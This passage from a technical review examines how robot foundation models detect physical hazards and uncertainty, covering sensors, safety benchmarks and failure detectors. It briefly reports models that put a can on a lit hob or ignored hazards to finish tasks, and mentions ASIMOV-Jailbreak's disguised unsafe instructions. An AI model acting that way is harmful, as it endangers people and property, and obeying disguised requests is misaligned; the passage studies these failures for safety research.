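A robot's failure to flag a hot pan is therefore poor evidence against its foundation model, because a robot with the same camera and no foundation model could also fail to flag it. Adding more physical facts to the model's web data would not give the robot a temperature reading from that pan.

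A fair test would keep the pretrained model fixed and add the sensor. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Safe-Night VLA*. They put two identical bottles in front of a robot, one filled with water at about 60°C and the other at about 20°C, and asked for the hot or the cold one. Each version of their VLA used the same frozen pretrained vision and language model and learned only how to turn its output into actions. The colour-only version succeeded in 32% of 50 trials, and the version with a thermal image in 78%.

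The pretrained model had no thermal component. It received temperatures as an ordinary false-colour image, and the policy learned to associate the word "hot" with bright regions. So web pretraining didn't prevent the robot from using temperature information, and may have helped.

### Caution without the extra sensor

Adding an infrared camera to every robot costs money, so Kim and colleagues tried using one only during training. Their third model for the wax task received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, matching the model that had infrared throughout.

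The model's colour images contained no more information about the current temperature than before, with an information score of 0.15, but the model got better at predicting how actions affect safety. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.522, compared with 0.695 for the model with infrared, and its timing varied more. In a kitchen, a robot using this model might take a pan off the heat before the food was cooked.

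For the rice, the team used conformal prediction to choose a new threshold. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they found the highest spill probability that each model had predicted during the chunk that caused the spill. They then set the threshold so that the robot should accept no more than about 12% of spill-causing chunks. These recordings show what happened when the arm moved, unlike KnowNo's calibration examples.

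The colour-only model needed a very strict threshold. It could pour only if it predicted less than a 2% chance of a spill, compared with 24% for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with each kind of bottle, the robots poured at these rates:

| Model | Filled bottle, where pouring causes a spill | Empty bottle, where pouring is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

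Both models kept spills close to the target. But with the colour-only model, the robot refused 82% of harmless pours because it could barely distinguish an empty bottle from a full one. With touch added, it still refused 40%.

### What thermal cameras add

Other teams have found large gains from thermal sensing. *ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives a thermal image to both a planner and a VLA. *MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a VLA that chooses among thermal, sound and radar sensors according to the task.

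| Study | Task | Colour camera only | With thermal sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Pick up an overheated battery | 30% | 80% |
| Son and colleagues | Turn off a hot hair straightener | 30% | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Pick up a drink of the requested temperature | 12.5–33.3% | 83.3% |

There were only 10 trials per task for the battery and the straightener, and 24 per model for the drinks.

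In Son and colleagues' work, the thermal image also changed the plan. Asked for a cold Coke, the planner added steps to fetch a cup of ice when the image showed that the can was warm. This strongly supports fixing the hot-pan problem at the planning stage, although the researchers gave the planner a list of possible steps and detailed guidance. Their colour scale covered only 20–35°C, so a mug at 40°C and a pan at 200°C would presumably look the same.

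A robot that chooses its sensors has to recognise when it needs one. The VLA built by Liu and colleagues chose the correct sensor in all 200 samples from unfamiliar tasks, but its instructions typically gave a clue, such as "hot drink" or "ringing phone". An instruction like "tidy the counter" gives no clue about heat, and the model can choose to use no extra sensor. If it treats a hot pan as routine when making that choice, it may leave the thermal camera unused and fail to detect the heat.

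Keeping every sensor on also has a drawback. When Liu and colleagues fed raw readings from all the sensors into their model, it identified the correct object in 91.7% of trials but handled it correctly in only 33.3%. To avoid relying on the model's choice, an engineer could add a fixed rule that stops the arm near anything above a set temperature. That rule would still need a reliable temperature reading, and Yu and colleagues warn that a material's emissivity (how readily it gives off infrared) can hide a temperature difference. Polished steel emits little infrared, so a hot steel pan can look cooler than it is.

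A model may also receive the temperature and fail to use it. In *Thermo-VLA* (2026), Chen, Luo and colleagues trained robots to pick out hot and cold objects, then swapped the objects' temperatures, so that milk that had been hot was now cold. The success rate of π0.5, which received the thermal image as an extra input, fell from 85% to 10%. The team's own model succeeded 45–50% of the time on two such selection tasks with its thermal signal switched off. The much lower rate for π0.5 suggests that it was choosing by appearance and so consistently picking the wrong object.

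Those associations came from the robot demonstrations, but web data could plausibly teach similar ones, such as that milk is cold. Pretraining might therefore do harm even when the robot has the right sensor. The experiment doesn't test this, because it didn't vary the pretraining. The team's own design, which adds thermal information to the colour features separately, reached 60% after the swap.

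### A cracked glass

A wine glass with a hairline crack looks like an intact one and weighs the same. If the safety constraint is "don't break the glass", the crack creates a prediction gap, because the camera may not show it before the glass breaks, though it will show the pieces afterward.

A robot can find larger cracks with a camera and then check them by touch. In *Robotic surface exploration with vision and tactile sensing for cracks detection* (2023), a robot located possible cracks in an image and ran a touch sensor along each one. This method can't find a crack that the robot didn't detect in the first image.

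Touch can also help a robot regulate its grip, but the benefit depends on how the model uses it. In *VT-WAM* (2026), a VLA that took touch as an extra input succeeded in 33.33% of trials on tasks such as inserting plugs, slightly below the 36.67% of π0.5 without touch. A world model that predicted how the touch sensor would deform reached 81.67%, compared with 56.67% for a vision-only world model. These results don't show that touch would reveal a hairline crack before the gripper closed.

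Sound might warn a robot that glass is cracking, but only after the robot has started to squeeze. *SAFE* (2026) describes how growing cracks produce high-frequency waves before damage becomes visible, so a robot that detects them could loosen its grip. A robot that loosens too far will drop the glass, so *SAFE* combines fracture detection with slip detection.

Engineers can train or test any of these signals properly only if they count breakage as a failure. In *TacPAC* (2026), a robot moving potato chips fails the trial if it delivers a crushed chip.

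### An unlabelled chemical

An unlabelled bottle of drain cleaner can create both kinds of gap. Spilling it is a prediction problem, like the rice. Putting it next to food or pouring it into a bucket that contains an incompatible cleaner is an estimation problem, because either action may violate a safety constraint without any visible sign.

If the bottle is clear, a camera can show the liquid's colour and level, but many different liquids are colourless. Lifting the bottle gives a rough idea of how much is left. Weight is a poor guide to what the liquid is, because a small amount of a dense liquid can weigh as much as a larger amount of a light one. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) reports a method that estimates how full sealed containers are, without lifting them, from how their surfaces vibrate when sounds are played nearby.

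Identifying the substance takes a different sensor. In *SLURP! Spectroscopy of Liquids Using Robot Pre-Touch Sensing* (2022), researchers fitted small near-infrared spectrometers to a robot's gripper and recognised liquids inside visually opaque containers without opening them. The system learned from example measurements, so it could fail to identify a chemical that was not among them.

A label would be much cheaper. A VLM that reads "sodium hydroxide" can draw on text about chemical burns from its web pretraining, which gives the robot a reason to be careful. The label could be wrong if someone has refilled the bottle. But a missing label is visible in an ordinary photograph, so a designer can have the robot ask about every unlabelled bottle without knowing what any contain.

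## Whether knowledge from text can replace handling experience

A warning label on a bottle of drain cleaner can make a planner cautious even if the bottle doesn't look novel. People are careful with mains cables and bleach without having been hurt by either, because someone warned them. If a planner gets the same warnings from web text, it may not matter that it fails to flag a hot pan, a thin glass or a corrosive chemical as novel when the robot first handles one.

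### Danger without novelty

Suppose *p* is the chance that the robot's next step causes harm, *H* is how bad the harm would be, and *c* is the cost of interrupting a person. The robot should ask when

*p* · *H* > *c*

If a burn is 100 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a burn is above 1%. Novelty matters here only as a clue to that chance, and it is often a poor one. An oddly shaped cushion is novel but harmless. Drain cleaner is as corrosive on the hundredth trip across the kitchen as on the first, but by then a novelty signal based on the robot's own data would no longer flag it. A planner that estimates the chance of a burn from text would have no reason to lower its estimate as the trips add up.

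Text also describes accidents that nobody wants a robot to learn about through practice, such as drain cleaner splashing onto someone's hands. Engineers who record demonstrations of carrying bottles won't stage that accident.

This argument holds only if the model estimates *p* reasonably well and the estimate changes what the robot does.

### Language models that watch for odd scenes

*Semantic anomalies* are situations in which a robot perceives each object correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, a car may correctly identify a traffic light on the back of a lorry, but it should not obey the light. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to monitor robots for such cases. The model's judgements matched human intuition both for systems with separate perception and control and for end-to-end policies, which turn camera images directly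 into actions.

However, anomalies and failures did not always coincide. End-to-end policies in particular could behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the scene. A monitor that reasons about meaning would presumably also miss a wet glass slipping out of a gripper. The researchers suggested tying the language model's output to the robot's capabilities, since a general-purpose model has no information about them.

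A later system, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), compares new observations with the robot's normal operation. Its designers collect observations from conditions where they know the robot is reliable, and store each one as an *embedding*, a feature vector that represents its meaning. A new observation *e* then gets an anomaly score against the store *D*. One score of this type is

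*s*(*e*; *D*) = −maxᵢ cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

where the *e*ᵢ are the stored embeddings. A stored observation compared with itself scores −1, the lowest possible value. To find out how normal observations score, the designers therefore have to leave each one out of the store while scoring it. If a new observation scores too high, a slower language model reasons about whether the robot should switch to a fallback plan. According to *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), the fast detector was better at detecting failures than GPT-4.

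That result only weakly supports replacing experience with text, because the observations in the store come from the robot's own operation, even though pretraining supplies the embeddings.

### What models know about physical danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test knowledge of hazards more directly. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. A model judges whether something is safe and is scored on how often it agrees with people (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). The best score, 84.3%, came from a model given a "constitution", a set of written rules for robot behaviour.

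Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) to test how well models understand everyday facts, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child hot coffee. The benchmark has written injury scenarios, images paired with physical constraints, and videos of dangerous situations. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it covers rare injuries better than the first version.

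*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, summarises the ASIMOV-2.0 results as three gaps:

- Models understand danger better in text than in video or when choosing actions.
- No model reasons adequately about the limits of a specific robot body, such as its maximum force or reach.
- Small models that run on the robot score lower than large models in the cloud.

The gap in knowledge about robot bodies is the most serious problem for the argument that text can replace handling experience, because the same grip can be safe for one gripper and too strong for another.

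Newer versions test models that control robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists what the benchmark measures: refusing tasks that break operating rules, stopping the robot in an emergency, asking a person to resolve ambiguity, and keeping the VLA away from infeasible or out-of-distribution tasks "where confidence is low". The benchmark therefore separates unfamiliar tasks from forbidden ones, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

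In November, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of instructions that each disguise an unsafe request. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. These are Google's own figures, and nobody outside the company has verified them. They also measure resistance to trickery, whereas a person who asks a robot to clear the counter isn't trying to trick it. The model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage.

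*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests language models on chemical hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions aligned with US workplace safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which a model must identify hidden dangers and respond to them. None of the 19 models tested was flawless, and the models adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Further training on safety examples substantially improved the smaller models, but more elaborate methods, such as specialised chemistry agents, helped surprisingly little. For a robot planner, a bottle of drain cleaner on its own is probably closer to a multiple-choice question, but the task seems more like a scenario if the bottle is next to an open bucket of something else.

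### Telling a model that it may abstain

A planner might register useful uncertainty but not report it because the prompt requires an answer. Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tested a simple remedy in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* They added a sentence to the prompt telling the VLM to answer "unknown" when it can't classify an image. They first released the work in 2025 as *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, so the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

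One test used 3,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Of these, 1,800 showed something from ten allowed categories, and the model was supposed to reject the other 1,200. A more specialised test used 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and 500 patterns of random lines. The model had to call each ECG normal or abnormal and reject the random lines. *Precision* is the share of rejected images that the model was right to reject, and *recall* is the share of images it should have rejected that it did reject.

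| Model | Photographs: precision | Photographs: recall | ECGs: precision | ECGs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.1% | 71.8% | 69.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 90.7% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97.6% | 98.6% | 39.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 100% |

The best models were nearly perfect on photographs. On ECGs, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 random patterns but also nearly 900 of the 1,000 real ECGs, for a precision of 36%. A kitchen robot that wrongly rejected familiar situations at that rate would rarely act.

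The sentence also helped with photographs blurred or covered in noise. Accuracy on the images that the models did classify rose considerably, because they rejected many they would otherwise have got wrong. To measure a model's doubt without labelled data, Wang and Nalisnick had it write 20 captions for the same image and converted them to embeddings. They then calculated

diversity = 1 − average cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)

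over all pairs of captions. Diversity rose as the images got noisier, and was higher for the images that the models rejected.

None of this worked for galaxies. The models sorted 5,000 galaxy images into four types, and disagreement among human volunteers served as the measure of each image's ambiguity. Accuracy fell as ambiguity rose, but letting the models abstain made little difference. The captions were no more diverse for ambiguous galaxies than for clear ones. Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked the specialised knowledge to recognise ambiguous galaxies, but they didn't test whether adding it would fix the problem.

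Whether handling a new object resembles the photographs or the galaxies depends on what the planner has to decide. It resembles the photographs if the decision is whether the robot has handled a wine glass before. A designer could write a prompt that lists the objects the robot has handled and tells the planner to answer "unknown" for anything else. Recognising a wine glass would then help the planner abstain. But the list has to come from the robot's records, so this approach also depends on experience.

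Judging whether a particular grip will hold is more like the galaxy example. A roboticist might notice a wet stem or a worn gripper pad and expect trouble, while a VLM with little data connecting such details to dropped glasses may miss their importance. The pan's temperature fits neither case, because the photograph may contain no clue for anyone, and caption diversity would then stay low. But unlike with galaxies, the model has seen plenty of relevant text, so asking "could this pan be hot?" may raise a doubt that the picture does not.

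### Naming a hazard and acting on it

Most safety benchmarks prompt models to look for hazards, but a robot clearing a counter has to notice them unprompted. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, tested the same models both ways in 30 simulated kitchens with six kinds of hazard. As a safety judge, the model had to identify any hazard in the scene, and as a planner, it received a household task and had to remove the hazard before continuing. In one scene, a phone lies in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife.

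To separate poor eyesight from poor planning, the team also ran both tests with an accurate written description of the objects in view. Even with that help, the gap was large:

| Model | Named the hazard as a judge | Removed it as a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |

Without the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5% as a judge and 33.1% as a planner. The team tested it on only 100 examples because of the cost, so its results for each type of hazard are uncertain. With descriptions, it named and removed every fire hazard, typically a stove left on. It named 85.7% of the hazards that threatened property, such as the phone in the sink, but removed only 35.7% of them.

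The planners failed despite being reasonably good at household tasks. Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard. Most of the wrong choices were steps towards the assigned goal, which suggests the models put finishing the task ahead of safety. The planning prompt even included an example of removing a different type of hazard.

The test may exaggerate the danger because the available actions covered moving, handling objects and operating appliances, but not calling a person, so a planner could not get credit for asking for help. However, every planner received the correct history of actions at each step, which made the test easier, and Torres-Fonseca and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real homes. The newest model they tested dates from 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

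Running the judge separately and passing its answer to the planner is a partial remedy. This raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's success with misused appliances from 0.7% to 71.1%, so the planner could often remove the hazard once the judge had identified it. But its average success across all hazards rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%, and its success with fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

The judge also raises false alarms. Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the team had put none. Suppose one kitchen scene in twenty is dangerous, and a judge catches 92.5% of the dangerous scenes but flags half of the safe ones. In 1,000 scenes, it would raise about 46 correct warnings and 475 false ones. Only about one warning in eleven would be correct, and people tend to switch off warnings that are wrong that often.

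Newer models still have this problem. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six current models unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Four, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Yet in tests by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots in real conditions, Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a doll but put a can on a lit hob and a tool in a toaster, according to Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*. The model had very likely encountered text about these dangers, since the larger models in SafetyALFRED named almost every fire hazard when given descriptions, but it is unclear from the reports whether anyone asked it about them.

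Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded acceptable risk 27% of the time across Robocurve's tests, and 88% of the time when the testers deliberately blurred the camera images. In Wang and Nalisnick's experiments, by contrast, noisier images made models abstain more often. The tasks were very different, but robots should at least have the option to report that they can't see properly.

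Models also vary greatly in how often they act on knowledge from text. On RoboRisk, a benchmark introduced in *LEASH* (2026), the rate of harmful outcomes ranged from 9.06% to 76.92% across six models. *LEASH* proposes a separate safety layer around the planner, with three checkpoints that apply the same safety rules as the planner.

### From a warning to a grip

Even a planner that acts on its warnings needs a policy that can carry them out. Suppose a gripper with two fingers lifts a wine glass of mass *m*. To stop it slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least

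*F* = *m*(*g* + *a*) / (2*μ*)

where *g* is gravitational acceleration, *a* is the upward acceleration of the arm, and *μ* is the friction between finger and glass. The force also has to stay below the level at which the glass breaks.

To lift a 150-gram glass very slowly with *μ* = 0.5, each finger has to press with about 1.5 newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* drops to 0.2, each finger has to press with 3.7 newtons. Suppose the rim breaks at 3 newtons (all these values are invented). Then a dry glass can be lifted by the rim, but gripping a wet one hard enough to lift it would break the rim.

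"Wine glasses are fragile" is true in both cases but gives neither number. Text can still help, because a model can estimate the mass from a picture and suggest a slow lift, which keeps *a* small, or a grip on the bowl instead of the rim. The friction depends on the particular gripper and glass, so the robot has to measure it or learn it from practice.

The comparison with people obscures this problem. Someone opening drain cleaner for the first time has carried thousands of other bottles, so the warning only has to change how they use an existing skill. A robot whose interaction data includes many bottles is in a similar position, but a robot without such data has no skill for the warning to change.

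A policy can also ignore a warning that the planner gives it in words. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that safety constraints written into a VLA's instructions can have little effect on its actions. A VLA may ignore safety wording that was absent from its training.

Their alternative is a filter that checks each action against a written constraint, such as avoiding contact with a particular object. Like the filter in the wax experiment, it computes a safety value *Q*(*z*, *a*) for the planned action, but here *z* represents the written constraint as well as the robot's observations. The robot carries out the planned action only if

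*Q*(*z*, *a*) ≥ *ε*

where *ε* is a small safety margin. Otherwise, the filter looks for a similar action that passes. In tests on picking up objects, wiping tables and stacking blocks, Tabbara and colleagues found that such filters reduced violations, and that part of the benefit carried over to constraints missing from the training. The filter learns *Q* from recorded robot movements, so it too needs interaction data to connect the words of a warning with the motions that would violate it.

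### The drain cleaner, the pan and the glass

Knowledge from text gives the most protection with the drain cleaner, because the danger follows from what the substance is, and a robot can often respond safely without any new skill by leaving the bottle where it is or asking a person. This works only if the label is legible and correct and something makes the planner consider hazards before it acts. If the robot has to carry the bottle itself, its policy must also be trained on handling similar bottles, including nearly empty ones.

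A planner can learn from text that pans may be hot, but not the temperature of the pan in front of it. If one pan in twenty is hot and a burn is 100 times as bad as an interruption, *p* · *H* is 5 and *c* is 1, so the robot should ask about every pan. Knowledge of kitchens can reduce the number of questions. A pan hanging on a hook is very unlikely to be hot, and if the chance is 0.1%, *p* · *H* falls to 0.1 and the robot can go ahead without asking. If the pan is beside a lit hob, the robot should ask or measure its temperature. Knowledge from text therefore protects the robot's owner when the scene contains clues like these and the planner uses them, or when the designers accept a robot that treats every doubtful pan as hot.

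Knowledge from text protects the wine glass least, because the warning applies to every wine glass and the difficulty is in handling the glass. A planner can use that knowledge to clear the other objects first and ask a person to move the glass. Once the robot picks it up, the outcome depends on the gripper's force and on whether the policy can detect a slip in time.

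## Measuring uncertainty against the robot's own experience

Researchers have built several warning signals that depend on a policy's training or on records of what the robot's arm has done. The signals differ in what counts as experience and in whether the warning comes before or after the gripper touches the object.

### Usefulness multiplied by the chance of success

SayCan, which *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced, chooses among skills that the robot already has, such as picking up a sponge. For each skill, a language model gives the probability that it is useful for the instruction, and a learned value function gives the probability that the robot can carry it out from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two:

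score(skill) = *p*(useful | instruction) · *p*(success | state)

The robot then performs the skill with the highest score. Suppose someone asks it to clear away a wine glass and wipe the counter (the numbers are invented):

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the wine glass | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the sink | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

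Moving the glass first is sensible, and the language model gives it the higher score. But the robot picks up the sponge because its estimated chance of lifting the glass is low. The rule always selects a skill, so the robot doesn't ask for help, and it may then wipe the counter with the glass still there. A designer who wants the robot to ask would have to add a threshold. The threshold would work better on the success estimate than on the final score, because an easy skill that has little to do with the request could also have a final score of 0.12.

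SayCan is therefore an exception to premise 3, but its success estimate is least reliable for objects the robot has never handled. If the value function was never trained on wine glasses, its estimate for one is an extrapolation. If it responds to the glass as it would to a plastic cup, it might give 0.85 instead of 0.20. The score would then be 0.51, and the robot would reach for the glass.

The raw outputs of SayCan's value functions also needed calibration before they could serve as probabilities. For picking, the developers rescaled them between the lowest value, typical of an impossible skill, and the highest, typical of a success. That gives every object a number between 0 and 1, but an estimate of 0.85 looks the same whether it is based on 500 attempts or none.

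### Disagreement between copies of a policy

One way to find out how much experience supports a policy's output is to train several copies of the policy and compare their outputs. The copies learn nearly the same behaviour where the training data contains many similar situations, but can differ where it contains few.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues applied this idea to policies that use *flow matching*, now the most common design for VLAs (*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, 2026). Such a policy starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a short sequence of motor commands. At each step, a network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment.

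Training several VLAs from scratch would cost too much, so the team took one pretrained policy and fine-tuned it twice on the same robot data in a different order. For an observation *o*, which includes the camera images and the instruction, their score is roughly

*D*(*o*) = average of (1/*N*) Σₛ [*s* / (1 − *s*)] · ‖*v*₁(*x*ₛ, *o*) − *v*₂(*x*ₛ, *o*)‖²

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two copies' velocities, *N* is the number of steps, and *x*ₛ is the partly formed action at stage *s*, which runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (a finished action). The average is over different random starting points. Weighting by *s* / (1 − *s*) provably makes the sum approximate the *KL divergence* between the copies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With ten steps, the weight rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so disagreement about a nearly finished movement counts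 most.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* points out that a robot can often grasp a cup in several equally good ways. Sampling several actions from one policy and measuring their spread would be simpler than computing *D*, but here the spread would be large even though every action would succeed. *D* would stay low if two copies of the policy had both learned the same range of grasps, because they would still agree with each other.

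To compare such signals, Römer and colleagues used ten long simulated tasks from LIBERO and correlated each task's uncertainty with the policy's success rate. A value of 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises, and 0 means no relationship:

| Signal | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled actions | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| Distance between the copies' final actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
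| Disagreement between velocities (*D*) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

For FastWAM, a policy built on a video model, the spread of actions was a misleading measure of uncertainty, because it tended to be larger on tasks where the robot did well.

The team also used *D* as an alarm while the robot worked. They set the thresholds from successful runs only, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on a real arm. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative, logpZO, which measures how unusual an observation is relative to the policy's training data.

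Novelty detectors are often criticized for stopping robots from doing things they would have done well. In that comparison, *D* correctly raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for another detector of unusual observations. At those rates, a detector based on unfamiliar images would interrupt a kitchen robot during more than four in ten of the jobs the robot could have finished alone. Measuring disagreement between policies avoids many of these interruptions because an unfamiliar image matters only if it changes what the copies would do.

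The real arm's tasks were to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls, and put a Lego brick in a drawer. The team made the scenes unfamiliar by adding background objects, such as fruit or a pan, that are common on the web but that the arm didn't have to handle. The tests therefore show that an unfamiliar pan next to the bowl need not cause a false alarm, but they don't show what *D* would do if the robot reached for the pan.

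That case is open to doubt because both copies come from the same pretrained model. If that model represents a wine glass much like a plastic cup, both copies may choose the same bad grip and agree on it. An ensemble of four raised balanced accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78%, but the extra copies came from the same pretrained model and increased the added computing time from 89 to 251 milliseconds per decision. Römer and colleagues warn that some tasks look simple but are hard because of what happens on contact, and gripping a wet glass might be one of them.

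Using *D* to choose what to practise gave better evidence that it tracks experience. The team collected new demonstrations mainly for tasks and starting positions where the copies disagreed most. After 150 demonstrations, average success on the three real tasks was 47%, 8 to 25 percentage points higher than with other ways of choosing. High disagreement evidently marked situations where more practice would help.

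In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a signal that needs no second copy of the policy. It measures how sharply the path from random numbers to finished action bends, and they report that it detects failing runs at least as well as methods that take more computation. With only one policy, though, a bend might reflect either a lack of practice or a choice between two good grasps.

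### Counting successful demonstrations

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates more directly how much successful practice the robot has had. For each moment in each successful demonstration, a computer generates a random list of equally likely +1s and −1s. A small network then learns to predict the list from the VLA's internal features at that moment.

The lists contain no pattern to learn. If *n* moments have the same features, the best the network can do is predict the average of their *n* lists, in which the +1s and −1s increasingly cancel out as *n* grows. For an average list *c̄* with *d* entries,

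E[‖*c̄*‖² / *d*] = 1/*n*

The size of the prediction works as an inverse count of experience. A state that appeared once scores 1, and a state that appeared 100 times scores about 0.01. For a state that never appeared, the network has to generalise from similar ones, so the count is only an estimate.

The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. Huang and colleagues combine the scores so far into one number *u* and convert it into a probability:

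*p*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(*αu* − *β*))

The constants *α* and *β* are fitted to a small set of runs labelled as successes or failures. Because only successful demonstrations count towards the score, a robot that dropped its first wine glass would not treat the next one as familiar. As with nearest-neighbour distance, though, one slow demonstration could inflate the count.

Unlike many failure detectors, VLAConf can estimate the chance of success before the arm moves. The team measured its accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. With π0.5 in simulation, VLAConf scored 0.082 before the robot started and 0.067 once it was under way, compared with 0.094 for always predicting the average success rate. Less than half of the improvement over that baseline was therefore available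 before the robot moved. During the runs, VLAConf's AUROC for failures was 87.6%, compared with 57.1% for DeepSVDD, a novelty detector that also learned from successful demonstrations.

The real-robot results are less encouraging. If a task succeeds at a rate *r*, always predicting *r* gives a Brier score of *r*(1 − *r*), which can be compared with the reported scores:

| Task | Successful runs | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, always predicting *r* |
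|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

This is a hard comparison because no one knows *r* exactly in advance. But VLAConf did not beat the constant prediction on any task, so these scores are no evidence that it could pick out the runs that would fail.

Huang and colleagues also tested it in simulation with changed objects, layouts, cameras and lighting. On one of these benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus, its Brier score was 0.033, compared with 0.175 for averaging a VLA's confidence over rewordings of the instruction. But they refitted *α* and *β* using labelled runs from each changed benchmark. A robot facing its first wine glass has no labelled runs with wine glasses, so the result doesn't apply to first encounters.

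In another simulated test, the robot briefly handed control to an expert policy when the estimate was low. Handing over in 10% of runs raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while handing over in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. However, the researchers picked the runs after scoring the complete recordings, which a working robot can't do. Success was lower, at 92.0%, when they handed over in 30% of runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

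### Failure signals inside the policy

Practice matters mainly because it makes failure less likely, so a detector could learn to recognise failure directly. *SAFE*, a 2025 detector for VLAs unrelated to the fracture-sensing system of the same name, does this using the policy's internal features. *SAFE* plots these features for ten LIBERO tasks and shows that failing runs from different tasks move into the same region. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

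The detector is a small network *g*, trained on successful and failed runs. In one version, it converts the features *e* at each moment into a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

where σ is the function that keeps each term between 0 and 1. The robot stops or calls a person when *s*ₜ crosses a threshold that varies over the run. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs, to limit how often a good run triggers an alarm.

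The developers compared this version with other signals on several VLAs in simulation. These are average AUROCs:

| Signal | Tasks used to train the detector | Tasks held out from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the VLA's action numbers (highest-scoring version) | 55.8% | 61.6% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Distance from the features of earlier runs | 81.3% | 73.9% |
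| *SAFE* | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The probabilities that VLAs assigned to their action numbers predicted failure only slightly better than chance, though only two of the VLAs produce such numbers. A VLA's confidence in its next movement is thus a poor guide to failure, even though that confidence was shaped by robot data. Distance from earlier runs worked as well as *SAFE* on tasks the detector had seen, but its performance dropped more on other tasks. *SAFE* argues that a VLA will often meet new tasks, so treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too restrictive.

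The held-out tasks were excluded from the detector's training, but not necessarily from the policy's. The LIBERO test used VLAs that their developers had already fine-tuned on that benchmark, so the policies had very likely learned from demonstrations of the held-out tasks. The other test environment, SimplerEnv, recreates scenes from existing robot datasets. The results therefore show that signs of failure carry over between tasks, but not what happens inside a VLA when it reaches for an object missing from its robot data.

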